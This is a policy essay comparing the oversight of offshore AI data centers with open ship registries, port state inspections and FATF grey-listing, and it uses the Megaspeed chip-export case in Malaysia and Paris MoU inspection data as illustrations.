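# Flags of convenience, port inspections and FATF grey-listing as models for governing offshore AI computing

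## AI computing abroad and the question of who answers for it

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, many of them from the U.S. company Nvidia. The chips are mounted in racks in data centers, which are large buildings with high-capacity power lines, cooling equipment and fast network links. To train a model, a company runs vast amounts of data through thousands of these chips, often for weeks. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses chips each time a user sends it a request.

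Engineers can start and monitor computing jobs over a network, so an AI company's chips need not be in the same country as the company. AI firms increasingly rent or build capacity abroad, where electricity may be cheaper or permits quicker. This computing is hard to supervise. The company's home government may have rules for AI firms but no inspectors at the site, while the host government could send inspectors but may have little wish to enforce rules that would drive away an industry that brings in money. Governments faced the same difficulty decades ago, when shipowners registered their ships in distant countries and money moved to banks that did little to check where it came from. They responded with duties for the countries that register ships, inspections in foreign ports, and a public list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Those measures have a long, mixed record,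 and parts of them might work for data centers.

### Who owns, runs and rents a data center

A data center usually involves several companies. The owner holds the building, and the operator, which is often the same company, runs the data center or sells cloud service from it. The tenant is the AI firm that rents or uses the computing capacity. The host state is the country where the building stands, and the home state is the country where the tenant has its headquarters. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian developer Firmus for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia (Wang, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, 2026). In this case OpenAI is the tenant and Firmus is the operator, while the United States is the home state and Malaysia is the host state.

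All three governments can claim jurisdiction over what happens at those two sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two principles of international law that matter most. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its own soil, or conduct that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Malaysia therefore has a claim over the buildings and everything done in them, the United States over OpenAI, and Australia over Firmus. The United States and China both use the nationality principle to make their companies hand over data on request, wherever they store it. A market state, meaning a country where the tenant wants customers, can add conditions of its own.

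A legal claim over computing abroad does not by itself give a government control of it. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government's ability to obtain records or stop a job depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and its agreements with other states. A U.S. regulator can fine OpenAI at home, but it needs Malaysia's consent to enter a server hall there. A Malaysian inspector can enter the hall but can learn very little from looking at the machines about what work they are doing or for whom.

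### How much compute is abroad, and who runs it

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a data center's operator comes from a different country than the one hosting it. In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute" projects. They followed up by hand where the answer was unclear, and researchers checked every entry before adding it to the dataset. The final dataset had 775 built or planned projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of total investment. It excluded projects in the United States, where U.S. jurisdiction is not in doubt. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the team used reported investment as a proxy for compute.

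| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

U.S. companies run fewer than one project in five, but their projects are larger and make up about 75% of investment with a known operator. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of all investment at roughly 53%, or about 49% without Chinese companies' data centers inside China.

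To reach a world figure, they start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of world capacity is in the United States. U.S. companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives the United States some legal claim on about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% raises the result to about 80%. This is a rough estimate, as they acknowledge. Synergy's figure is based on existing hyperscale (very large) data centers, while the 775 projects include plans that may never be built. Public information on Chinese projects is poor, which probably inflates the U.S. share. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

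The bottom row of the table matters at least as much as the top one in determining who answers for offshore compute. Researchers who examined each project could not identify the operators of more than half from public sources. Some of these projects were plans with no operator yet, and the host government may well know more than is public. But another government that wanted to use the nationality principle would often first have to find out who the operator was.

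Interest in Washington has grown since then. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper, opens with the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 that damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. U.S. developers are looking abroad because power connections at home can take years and local opposition to data centers is growing, while other countries offer cheap energy, fast permits and subsidies. Training can happen almost anywhere, though inference benefits from being close to users. Brookings lists four risks: spies could steal a model or sabotage a site, a host government could use its own laws to compel disclosure or change operations, the United States could come to depend on sites it cannot easily replace, and an enemy could bomb them. Brookings frames the policy question as which assets and workloads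 may go to which countries and on what conditions.

That framing is sensible, but it reflects the home state's perspective. (The project also has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of a large cloud operator.) The paper treats the host state mainly as a government that might overuse its legal powers. A host state that has those powers but does not use them is a different problem, and Malaysia spent November 2026 dealing with an example.

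### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and sells computing on them. The company, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business, was called 7Road International until March 2023. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg later described it as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets (Cheong and Liang, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026).

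Malaysia is the host state because Megaspeed's main data centers are there. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rents floor space in Malaysia and brings in its own servers and chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a site in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If so, Alibaba was the tenant and China the home state, while YTL and Speedmatrix shared the operator's role, with YTL running the building and Speedmatrix selling the computing. Malaysian officials call Speedmatrix a tenant because it rents the space, but here the term refers to whoever uses the chips. Singapore has a claim on Megaspeed under the nationality principle. The United States has no site, operator or tenant in the case, but its export rules continue to apply to the chips after they leave the country.

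U.S. authorities suspect Megaspeed of diversion, meaning that restricted chips went on to China in breach of those rules. Reporters have also described a Chinese firm using the chips remotely while they stay in Malaysia. The legal position of remote use is different. Nvidia has said, according to Thairath Online, that export rules allowed Megaspeed's cloud services, and the U.S. government addressed remote access in a rule in November 2026. Remote access is also harder for a host state to notice, because it involves no shipment for customs to inspect.

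The public evidence for remote access is fairly strong. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records showing about $13.3 billion in computing deals in 2024 and 2025, including contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), often mentions Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, in connection with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. These contracts are good evidence that Alibaba meant to use Megaspeed's chips, but they don't show what Alibaba ran on them. If Nvidia is right about the rules, renting the capacity was not an offense.

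The public evidence for diversion is weaker. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office published a letter repeating one investigation's findings, including near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data center where U.S. officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. A year later, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported that two Chinese firms had installed advanced Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Neither finding establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired a U.S. law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Nvidia says its own inquiries found no diversion, and YTL Power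 denies helping China obtain chips, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were known, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The United States moved first. Its investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and U.S. agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), however, relays a New York Times report that Commerce halted its probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. The two accounts differ on why Commerce stepped back.

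On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex, to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by U.S. export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

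Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's own laws, and that officers had released Huang because they had no basis to prosecute, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Malaysia was the only government with the machines on its soil, but it had the least information to act on. It requires no permit to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required one to export or re-export advanced U.S. chips, or to move them through the country. The trade ministry had visited data centers where Speedmatrix had space. After some took the visits as clearance, the ministry insisted that they were routine and had cleared nobody, as Tan reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). It was still reviewing whether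 chips had left the country improperly. After the U.S. listing, the ministry's investment agency prepared to advise every data center operator in Malaysia to shut out the seven companies. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Commerce had listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, and that the ministry had to explain that the company, an Indonesian subsidiary, did not operate there. By December 3 DayOne, a large data center owner, had cut its ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). These reports mention China as the suspected destination of the chips and the home of Alibaba, but hardly at all as a regulator.

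### Three models from shipping and banking

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, called the flag state, whose law governs it on the high seas. Some countries keep an open registry, which accepts ships from foreign owners with little or no tie to the country. Critics call these flags "flags of convenience." Shipowners can therefore choose their regulator, which earns fees from the ships it registers. A government that courts foreign data centers has a similar interest in being easy to deal with, but it has an advantage over a flag state because the data centers stay on its territory, while most of a flag state's ships do not.

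A ship registered in a country with lax oversight still has to enter foreign ports, where the authorities can inspect it and detain it if it is substandard. This is called port state control. Under the Paris MoU, a 1982 agreement, European states and Canada share these inspections and rank flags by the results. Data centers do not travel, but their tenants need foreign chips and foreign customers, and a foreign government may be able to set conditions on access to either.

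The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded by the G7 countries in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and assesses whole countries against them. In mutual evaluations, officials from other countries review a state's laws and how well they work in practice. The FATF puts states that have agreed to fix serious gaps on its public grey list, which banks and investors can see. Of the three models, only this one directly addresses governments that have rules on paper but do little with them.

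### When a host state is answerable

All three models are attempts to make a government answer for private companies that it would sooner leave alone. Call a host state answerable for its data centers if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a duty, owed to someone outside its own government, to prevent certain harms by the firms it hosts.
2. It can know who is using the chips and, at least roughly, for what.
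3. Others check how well it does this.
4. It loses something it values when it fails.

The conditions depend on one another. A government that cannot find out who its tenants are will breach its duty without noticing. If nobody checks, it can report success every year, and if failure has no consequences, it will ignore a critical report.

Malaysia only partly met the conditions of duty and knowledge in the Megaspeed case. The ministry declared that Malaysia would not let itself become a channel for evading export controls, but its permit rule covers only chips leaving the country, not the use of chips in Johor by a Chinese firm or anyone else. The government could visit a site and count servers, but without an import permit it had no licensing file to compare the count with, and a server count does not identify remote users. Proposed know-your-customer checks are meant to close this gap by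 requiring operators to establish who their customers are.

U.S. agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, and if the senator's letter is right, U.S. officials also looked inside a Malaysian data center. They were examining a company and its chips, not how well Malaysia supervised them.

Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 were running, so the country had a lot to lose if the deals fell through. But the financing stalled ten days before Commerce listed anyone, and no outside body had found fault with Malaysia's supervision. Projects unconnected to Megaspeed were also affected, and no one had told the Malaysian government what it would have to change for lending to resume.

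## How open ship registries work and what a flag state owes

Four conditions make a host state answerable, and shipping law has most fully developed the first, a duty owed to others for what private companies do. Every flag state owes this duty for the ships on its register, even though the shipowners are its paying customers.

### How a ship gets its flag

Most large ships belong to a company that owns nothing else, which protects the rest of the fleet from that ship's creditors. This company applies for registration, usually through a lawyer or agent, and the people who control it may work in Athens or Shanghai. Liberia, for example, requires the owner to be a Liberian company or a foreign company enrolled with the registry, and a lawyer can arrange either from abroad. The registry's main office may also be abroad. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries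 under contract with the two governments.

The applicant sends proof of ownership, evidence that the previous registry has removed the ship, insurance papers and the ship's safety certificates. Registry staff look up the ship's IMO number, an identifier that stays with the hull through every sale and change of name. (The IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping.) They check the ship's age, and the more careful registries also check its record in port inspections and whether it or its owner is under sanctions. Staff rely mostly on a classification society, a private body of marine surveyors, to assess the ship's physical condition.

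The owner pays a registration fee and then an annual tax based on the ship's tonnage. Open registries generally do not tax profits from international voyages. If the papers are in order, the registry can issue a provisional certificate within a day or two, and a permanent one follows some months later. The crew paints the new home port on the stern, often Monrovia or Majuro, although the ship may never call there.

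Once a ship is registered, the flag state's law covers safety, crew contracts and crimes on board. Other countries normally need the flag state's consent to stop or board it on the high seas. In a foreign port, the ship also comes under local law.

An owner who wants to leave a registry needs the consent of any bank that holds a mortgage on the ship. The owner then settles its debts to the old registry, collects a deletion certificate and applies to the new registry. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage or in a port of call, except after a real sale or a change of registry, and the second exception covers most flag changes. The ship often keeps its classification society, which reissues the safety certificates in the name of the new flag. Because leaving is easy, a registry that becomes stricter can lose customers within weeks.

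### From Panama and Liberia to half the world's tonnage

Panama was the first large open registry. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners, the Reliance and the Resolute, moved them to the Panamanian flag so that the ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed to escape U.S. wages and crewing rules, and in 1925 Panama passed a law that opened its registry to foreigners. Edward Stettinius, a former U.S. secretary of state, set up Liberia's registry in 1948 with American partners, who ran it from New York. By the late 1960s Liberia's registry had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world.

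Liberia again has the largest registry. At the start of 2026 its ships could carry 447 million deadweight tons (the weight of cargo, fuel and stores a ship can take), against 350 million for Panama and 318 million for the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) gives a world total of 2.53 billion tons, so the three registries hold about 18%, 14% and 13% of it. Together with Singapore and Hong Kong, they hold 58%.

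Most owners of ships under open flags are based outside the flag state. Greek companies own 397 million tons, Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million. European owners control about 36% of the world fleet but keep only 16% of it under European flags, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping research institute.

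The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global body of transport unions, has campaigned against open registries since 1948 and lists more than 40 flags of convenience. Its basic test is whether the real ownership and control of a ship lie outside the country whose flag it flies. In 1970, a British government inquiry led by Lord Rochdale proposed a fuller test based on six features of the flag country. Such a country lets foreigners own its ships, makes it easy to join and leave the register, charges little tax beyond tonnage fees, and allows foreign crews. It is small and does not need the ships itself, though the fees matter to its budget. It also lacks both the power and the administrative machinery to enforce rules on the owners, and has no wish to control them.

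Only the last of the Rochdale features concerns how well a country supervises its ships, and the ITF's basic test does not measure this. The Cayman Islands are on the ITF list, yet European and Canadian inspectors examined Cayman ships 299 times from 2023 to 2025 without detaining one, according to the Paris MoU's 2025 annual report, *Port State Control*. An outsider can infer from foreign ownership that a government has an incentive to be lax, but not that it has been lax. The same applies to a country full of foreign-owned data centers.

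### The genuine link

The main treaty is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Under article 91, each state sets its own conditions for giving ships its nationality, but there must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. The convention does not define this link. It could mean that some of the owners or crew must come from the flag state, which would end most open registries, or only that the flag state must actually supervise the ship.

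Article 94 requires a flag state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register of its ships and have a qualified surveyor examine each one before registration and at intervals afterward. Officers must be properly qualified, and the state's rules on construction, equipment and crew conditions must conform to generally accepted international standards. The state must also hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. If another country has clear grounds to believe that a flag state has not exercised proper control over a ship, it can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, fix the problem. Article 94 does not allow the complaining country to remove the ship from the register or treat it as having no flag.

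Open registries won an early victory in 1960, when the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the IMO's safety committee had not been properly formed. The IMO's founding treaty reserved at least eight seats on the committee for the largest ship-owning nations, but the members had passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. The court concluded that nations should be ranked by registered tonnage, and it did not need to decide what counted as a genuine link between a ship and its flag state.

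The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court that UNCLOS created, took up that question in 1999. The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish, its charterer Swiss and its crew mostly Ukrainian. Guinea seized it in 1997. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had no right to bring the claim because it had no genuine link to the ship. The ship's provisional registration certificate had also expired some weeks before the seizure.

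The tribunal rejected both objections in its judgment, Saiga (No. 2). It held that the purpose of the genuine link is to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to test whether a registration is valid. In the Virginia G case of 2014, about a Panamanian tanker that Guinea-Bissau had seized, the tribunal went further and held that a state does not have to establish a link before it grants its flag. Once the state has registered the ship, it must exercise effective control over it, and the tribunal treated this control as the substance of the link.

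After these judgments, the genuine link requirement is hardly a barrier to registration. Critics rightly see this as a defeat for anyone who hoped to use article 91 against open registries. But the judgments also shifted attention from who owns a ship to how the flag state regulates it, which is easier to check and harder to fake with a nominal office and a local lawyer.

Governments had already tried to fix the link by treaty. The UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, adopted in Geneva in 1986, would have required the flag state's nationals to have a sufficient part in either owning or crewing its ships, whichever the state chose. The owner would also have needed a company or a representative in the country. The convention was to enter into force once 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage had joined, but fewer than 20 have. The open registries held so much of the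 world's tonnage that the tonnage condition gave them something close to a veto. The IMO's legal committee is now working on voluntary guidelines for registration, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

### When a state answers for a private company

International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as acts of a state, but a state can still be responsible for failing to prevent them. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle covers data centers as well as harbors, but because it requires knowledge, a government could try to avoid responsibility by not investigating.

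A more demanding version came from deep-sea mining. Under UNCLOS, a company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, much as a state gives a ship its flag. The Pacific island of Nauru wanted to sponsor a company but could not have paid for a major accident, so it asked how much it would be risking. ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

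A sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its company obeys the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. The state must use adequate means and its best possible efforts, but it does not guarantee the result and so is not liable every time the company breaks a rule. The Chamber explained that the law often takes this middle course because holding a state liable for every private violation would be unreasonable, while letting it disclaim all responsibility for private conduct would be unsatisfactory.

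Best efforts might sound like a soft standard, but the opinion has a good deal of content:

- The state must pass laws and take administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. A contract with the company is not enough.
- It must be vigilant in enforcing them, which includes monitoring what private operators do. The Chamber took this point from an earlier judgment about pulp mills on the river between Uruguay and Argentina.
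- The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and measures that were once sufficient can become insufficient as science and technology advance.
- Some duties apply directly to the state, among them taking a precautionary approach, ensuring that environmental impact assessments take place and making sure that victims have a way to seek compensation.

The Chamber also declined to set a lower standard for poor countries. If it had, companies from rich countries could have set up subsidiaries in poor ones and sought sponsorship there to face lighter rules. The Chamber warned that sponsoring states "of convenience", a clear reference to shipping, would undermine uniform protection of the seabed.

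The Chamber acknowledged a gap in this scheme. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, and its sponsoring state did everything that diligence required, nobody owes the remainder. The Chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority, which licenses the mining, might set up a trust fund for such cases. A careless state is liable only if the victim proves that its carelessness caused the damage.

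In 2015 the full tribunal applied the same reasoning to ships. A fisheries commission of seven West African countries had asked what flag states owed its members when foreign boats fished illegally in their waters. The tribunal answered that a flag state must take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to ensure that its boats do not fish illegally there. It must forbid them to fish without the coastal state's permission, ensure that they are properly marked, and set penalties heavy enough to deter violations and take away the profit. When a coastal state reports a violation, the flag state must investigate and report back on what it did. The flag state is liable for its own lack of diligence, not for the boat's offense, so the number of offenses does not determine whether it is liable.

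Neither opinion is binding, though courts and governments treat both as strong statements of the law. Due diligence suits a host state better than a guarantee would, because no government can promise that nobody will misuse a server hall. Outsiders can also ask the government what law it passed, who monitors the operators and what happened after the last complaint. But in both opinions the state had to secure compliance with existing rules, either the seabed regulations or the coastal states' fishing laws. No comparable international rules govern what a tenant may do with rented AI chips. This is partly why Malaysia's duty in the Megaspeed case was hard to define, as the rules at stake were mostly American.

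### Who does the inspecting

Few flag states have enough surveyors to examine their ships wherever they are. The main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, lets them delegate the work to classification societies, which are called recognized organizations when they survey and certify ships on a flag state's behalf. The flag state remains fully responsible for the certificates, but the shipowner usually picks the society from an approved list and pays it. A strict society can therefore lose business, much as a strict registry can.

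The Paris MoU publishes figures on how the societies perform. When inspectors find a fault serious enough to hold a ship in port, they decide whether the society that certified the ship was responsible for it. These are some of the results for 2025:

| Recognized organization | Certificates | Detainable deficiencies it was responsible for | Per 10,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 53,064 | 10 | 2 |
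| American Bureau of Shipping | 21,252 | 7 | 3 |
| Lloyd's Register | 33,329 | 22 | 7 |
| RINA | 23,909 | 46 | 19 |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 2,202 | 26 | 118 |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 598 | 16 | 268 |
| Other | 742 | 70 | 943 |

"Other" pools a number of small organizations. Their rate was about 500 times that of DNV, a Norwegian society. In the full table, the "other" group issued 0.3% of the certificates and accounted for 22% of the deficiencies. The problem with letting owners choose their society is that old and badly kept vessels tend to end up with the less demanding ones, so part of the difference must come from the ships.

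The big societies have the same conflict of interest as the small ones, but most perform well. They have reputations to protect, and insurers and banks often insist on a leading society. They have also had to defend themselves in court. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the oil company Total and RINA, the Italian society that had certified the ship. When victims of a Panamanian ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006 sued RINA, it claimed immunity because it had acted for Panama. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that immunity did not bar the claim if RINA had not been exercising public powers, and indicated that such certification work did not involve them.

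There is good evidence that delegation works where someone outside the arrangement measures the results and publishes them by organization name. A flag state's approval is much weaker evidence, since every organization in the table had a flag state's authorization to issue certificates.

### Auditing the flag state

The IMO audits flag states. The audits were voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2016. Roughly every seven years, auditors from other member states visit a country to examine whether it has put the main IMO treaties into its law, whether it has enough qualified staff and how it supervises its recognized organizations. They also examine how it carries out its duties as a port and coastal state. The country then draws up a plan to correct any faults they find.

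The IMO audit is the nearest thing in shipping to the third condition, that others check how well a state does its job. It is a gentle check, because the IMO circulates only general lessons in summaries that do not name the countries, and it has no power to penalize a state with a bad result. The Paris MoU adds a small reward for being audited. A ship can count as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag state has a good detention record and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. The state does not have to show that it did well in the audit.

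### Have registries raced to the bottom?

The U.S. Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates competition in ocean shipping, argues that many countries compete for registration fees by lowering standards and saving on inspections, until the fees no longer pay for adequate oversight. Responsible owners then bear higher costs than their rivals, according to the order that opened the Commission's *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025). The Commission has little faith in the International Maritime Organization, which cannot enforce registry standards or punish countries that ignore them. It also thinks that publicly naming bad flags often makes the conduct harder to detect.

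The logic is sound, but the order's best-known example does not support it. The Commission describes the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, as "registered in the Marshall Islands" and flagged in Singapore. The flag is what counts, and Singapore-flagged ships have one of the better inspection records in Europe, where inspectors detained 9 of them in 572 inspections in 2025.

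The ITF's case is mainly about labor. An owner who can choose any flag can choose one with weak labor law and hire the crew wherever wages are lowest. A Filipino sailor on a Greek-owned ship under the Liberian flag has no national union with power over the employer, and if the owner stops paying and abandons the ship, the flag state may do little to get the crew home. The ITF has responded with its own inspectors and with wage agreements that cover thousands of ships. It says most abandoned ships fly flags on its list. But most ships by tonnage also fly those flags, so the share of abandoned ships would have to be well above half to be strong evidence that these flags make abandonment more likely.

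Registries and shipowners answer that an owner's nationality has no bearing on a ship's safety. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, rates flag states each year on 19 criteria, including port inspections and the treaties they have joined. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark in the latest edition, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The registries can also point out that Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama were the first four countries to ratify the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum conditions for crews. The largest registries have grown because owners trust them to keep ships compliant, according to *Big Three* (2026) in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive.

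Shipowners are the registries' customers, so their table needs some independent support, which the Paris MoU's inspections partly provide. In 2025 inspectors detained ships in 4.7% of inspections for Liberia, 5.4% for Panama and 3.3% for the Marshall Islands. The combined rate for the three was 4.6%, against 4.0% for all other flags. That is clearly higher than the rates for Norway (1.8%) and Denmark (1.6%), but far below those for Cameroon (34%), Tanzania (28%) and the Comoros (24%), though inspectors saw fewer than 100 ships from each of those last three. The figures are not adjusted for the age and type of ship, and they cover only ships that call at European and Canadian ports.

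Panama is the clearest example of a large registry that raised its standards and lost part of its fleet as a result. Lloyd's List reported that Panama imposed new age limits after finding that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025. It also removed tankers that carried Iranian oil in breach of sanctions. Its fleet shrank by 1.9%. Panama has since moved from the middle to the best of the Paris MoU's three lists. Liberia's tonnage grew by 6.1% over the latest year of ISL's figures, though the figures don't show how much of that growth came from ships leaving Panama.

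The race to the bottom is real, but the biggest registries have mostly dropped out of it, probably because a detained ship costs its owner money every day, which makes a flag with a good record worth paying for. A registry with thousands of well-run ships would lose a lot from a bad reputation, while one with a few dozen old tankers would lose almost nothing and can still earn fees from ships that others turn away. Some owners now do without a registry altogether, and the IMO has identified 587 ships under false flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). If data centers follow the same pattern, the hosts to worry about are small newcomers rather than established ones such as Malaysia. None of this addresses the ITF's complaint about wages, because a ship can pass every inspection while its crew earns a fraction of what the owner's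 compatriots would.

The Commission's inquiry has moved slowly. It drew about 40 comments by the August 2025 deadline, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025), and was still "ongoing" in the Federal Maritime Commission's *64th Annual Report* (2026), which went to Congress that April. The Commission can act if it finds that foreign practices harm U.S. trade. In a separate case, it investigated Spain for refusing certain ships entry to Spanish ports. After 22 months, it proposed limits on Spanish imports and a $200,000 fee on Spanish-flagged vessels entering American ports, according to Schuler's *U.S. Shipping Regulator Proposes $200,000 Fees on Spanish Ships Over Port Ban* (2026). A similar fee on ships from a lax registry would fall on the owners who chose that registry, and they could avoid it by changing flag.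 The registry would then lose the fees from owners that it was lax to attract.

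## How port states inspect foreign ships and rank their flags

Port state control at first focused on labor. On March 2, 1978, several countries around the North Sea signed a memorandum in The Hague, agreeing to check living and working conditions on foreign ships in their ports. Two weeks later the Amoco Cadiz, a supertanker under the Liberian flag, lost its steering off Brittany, ran aground and spilled about 220,000 tons of crude oil. Liberia was responsible for the ship's safety, but the oil came ashore in France. Public anger pushed European governments toward an agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Ministers met in Paris in December 1980, and in January 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen countries signed the Paris MoU, which replaced the Hague memorandum that July.

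Each of these countries could already inspect ships on its own. But a port that was stricter than its neighbors could lose traffic to them, and a ship that called at five ports might face five inspections. The signatories therefore agreed to inspect by the same rules, divide the work and share the results. At first each country promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Since 2011 they have chosen ships by risk instead. The agreement now has 27 member authorities, and Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. According to the IMO, there are eight other regional agreements, and the U.S. Coast Guard runs its own program. The IMO regards port inspections as a second line of defense behind the flag state.

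### Why a port can inspect a foreign ship

A port is part of a country's territory, and a ship that enters it voluntarily comes under the jurisdiction of that country, the port state. The port state can generally refuse entry or set conditions for it, except when a ship is in distress. The main treaties on safety, pollution and labor also give port states specific powers to check certificates and hold a dangerous ship. Under article 219 of UNCLOS, a port state that finds a ship unseaworthy and a threat to the marine environment must, as far as practicable, stop it from sailing. Article 218 lets a port state prosecute a ship for illegal discharges on the high seas.

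The Paris MoU did not add to these powers. It is an understanding between maritime authorities, though EU law makes most of its rules binding on EU members. The Centre for International Law's consolidated text, *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), allows each authority to enforce only treaties that are in force and that its state has joined.

Port states that have ratified a safety treaty also apply it to visiting ships whose flag states have not. Under this principle, called no more favorable treatment, inspectors hold those ships to the same standard as ships from member states. The ships usually lack the treaty certificates that inspectors would otherwise accept as initial evidence of good condition, so they get a more detailed inspection. A flag state therefore cannot exempt the shipowners who register with it from a safety rule by refusing to ratify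 the treaty, at least on routes to countries that have ratified it. A ship becomes subject to the rule when its owner chooses to send it into the port, even if its flag state never agreed to the rule.

### One ship, from risk profile to ban

Suppose a 20-year-old bulk carrier sails under the flag of the Comoros. Its classification society and management company have average records, and no port state has detained it in the past three years. Before it reaches port, inspectors can look up its risk profile in THETIS, a database that the European Maritime Safety Agency runs. The system updates the profile daily, and a ship with five or more points counts as high risk.

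| Risk factor | Possible points | This ship, Comoros flag | Same ship, Panama flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Poorly performing classification society | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poorly performing management company | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
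| **Total** | | **5** | **3** |

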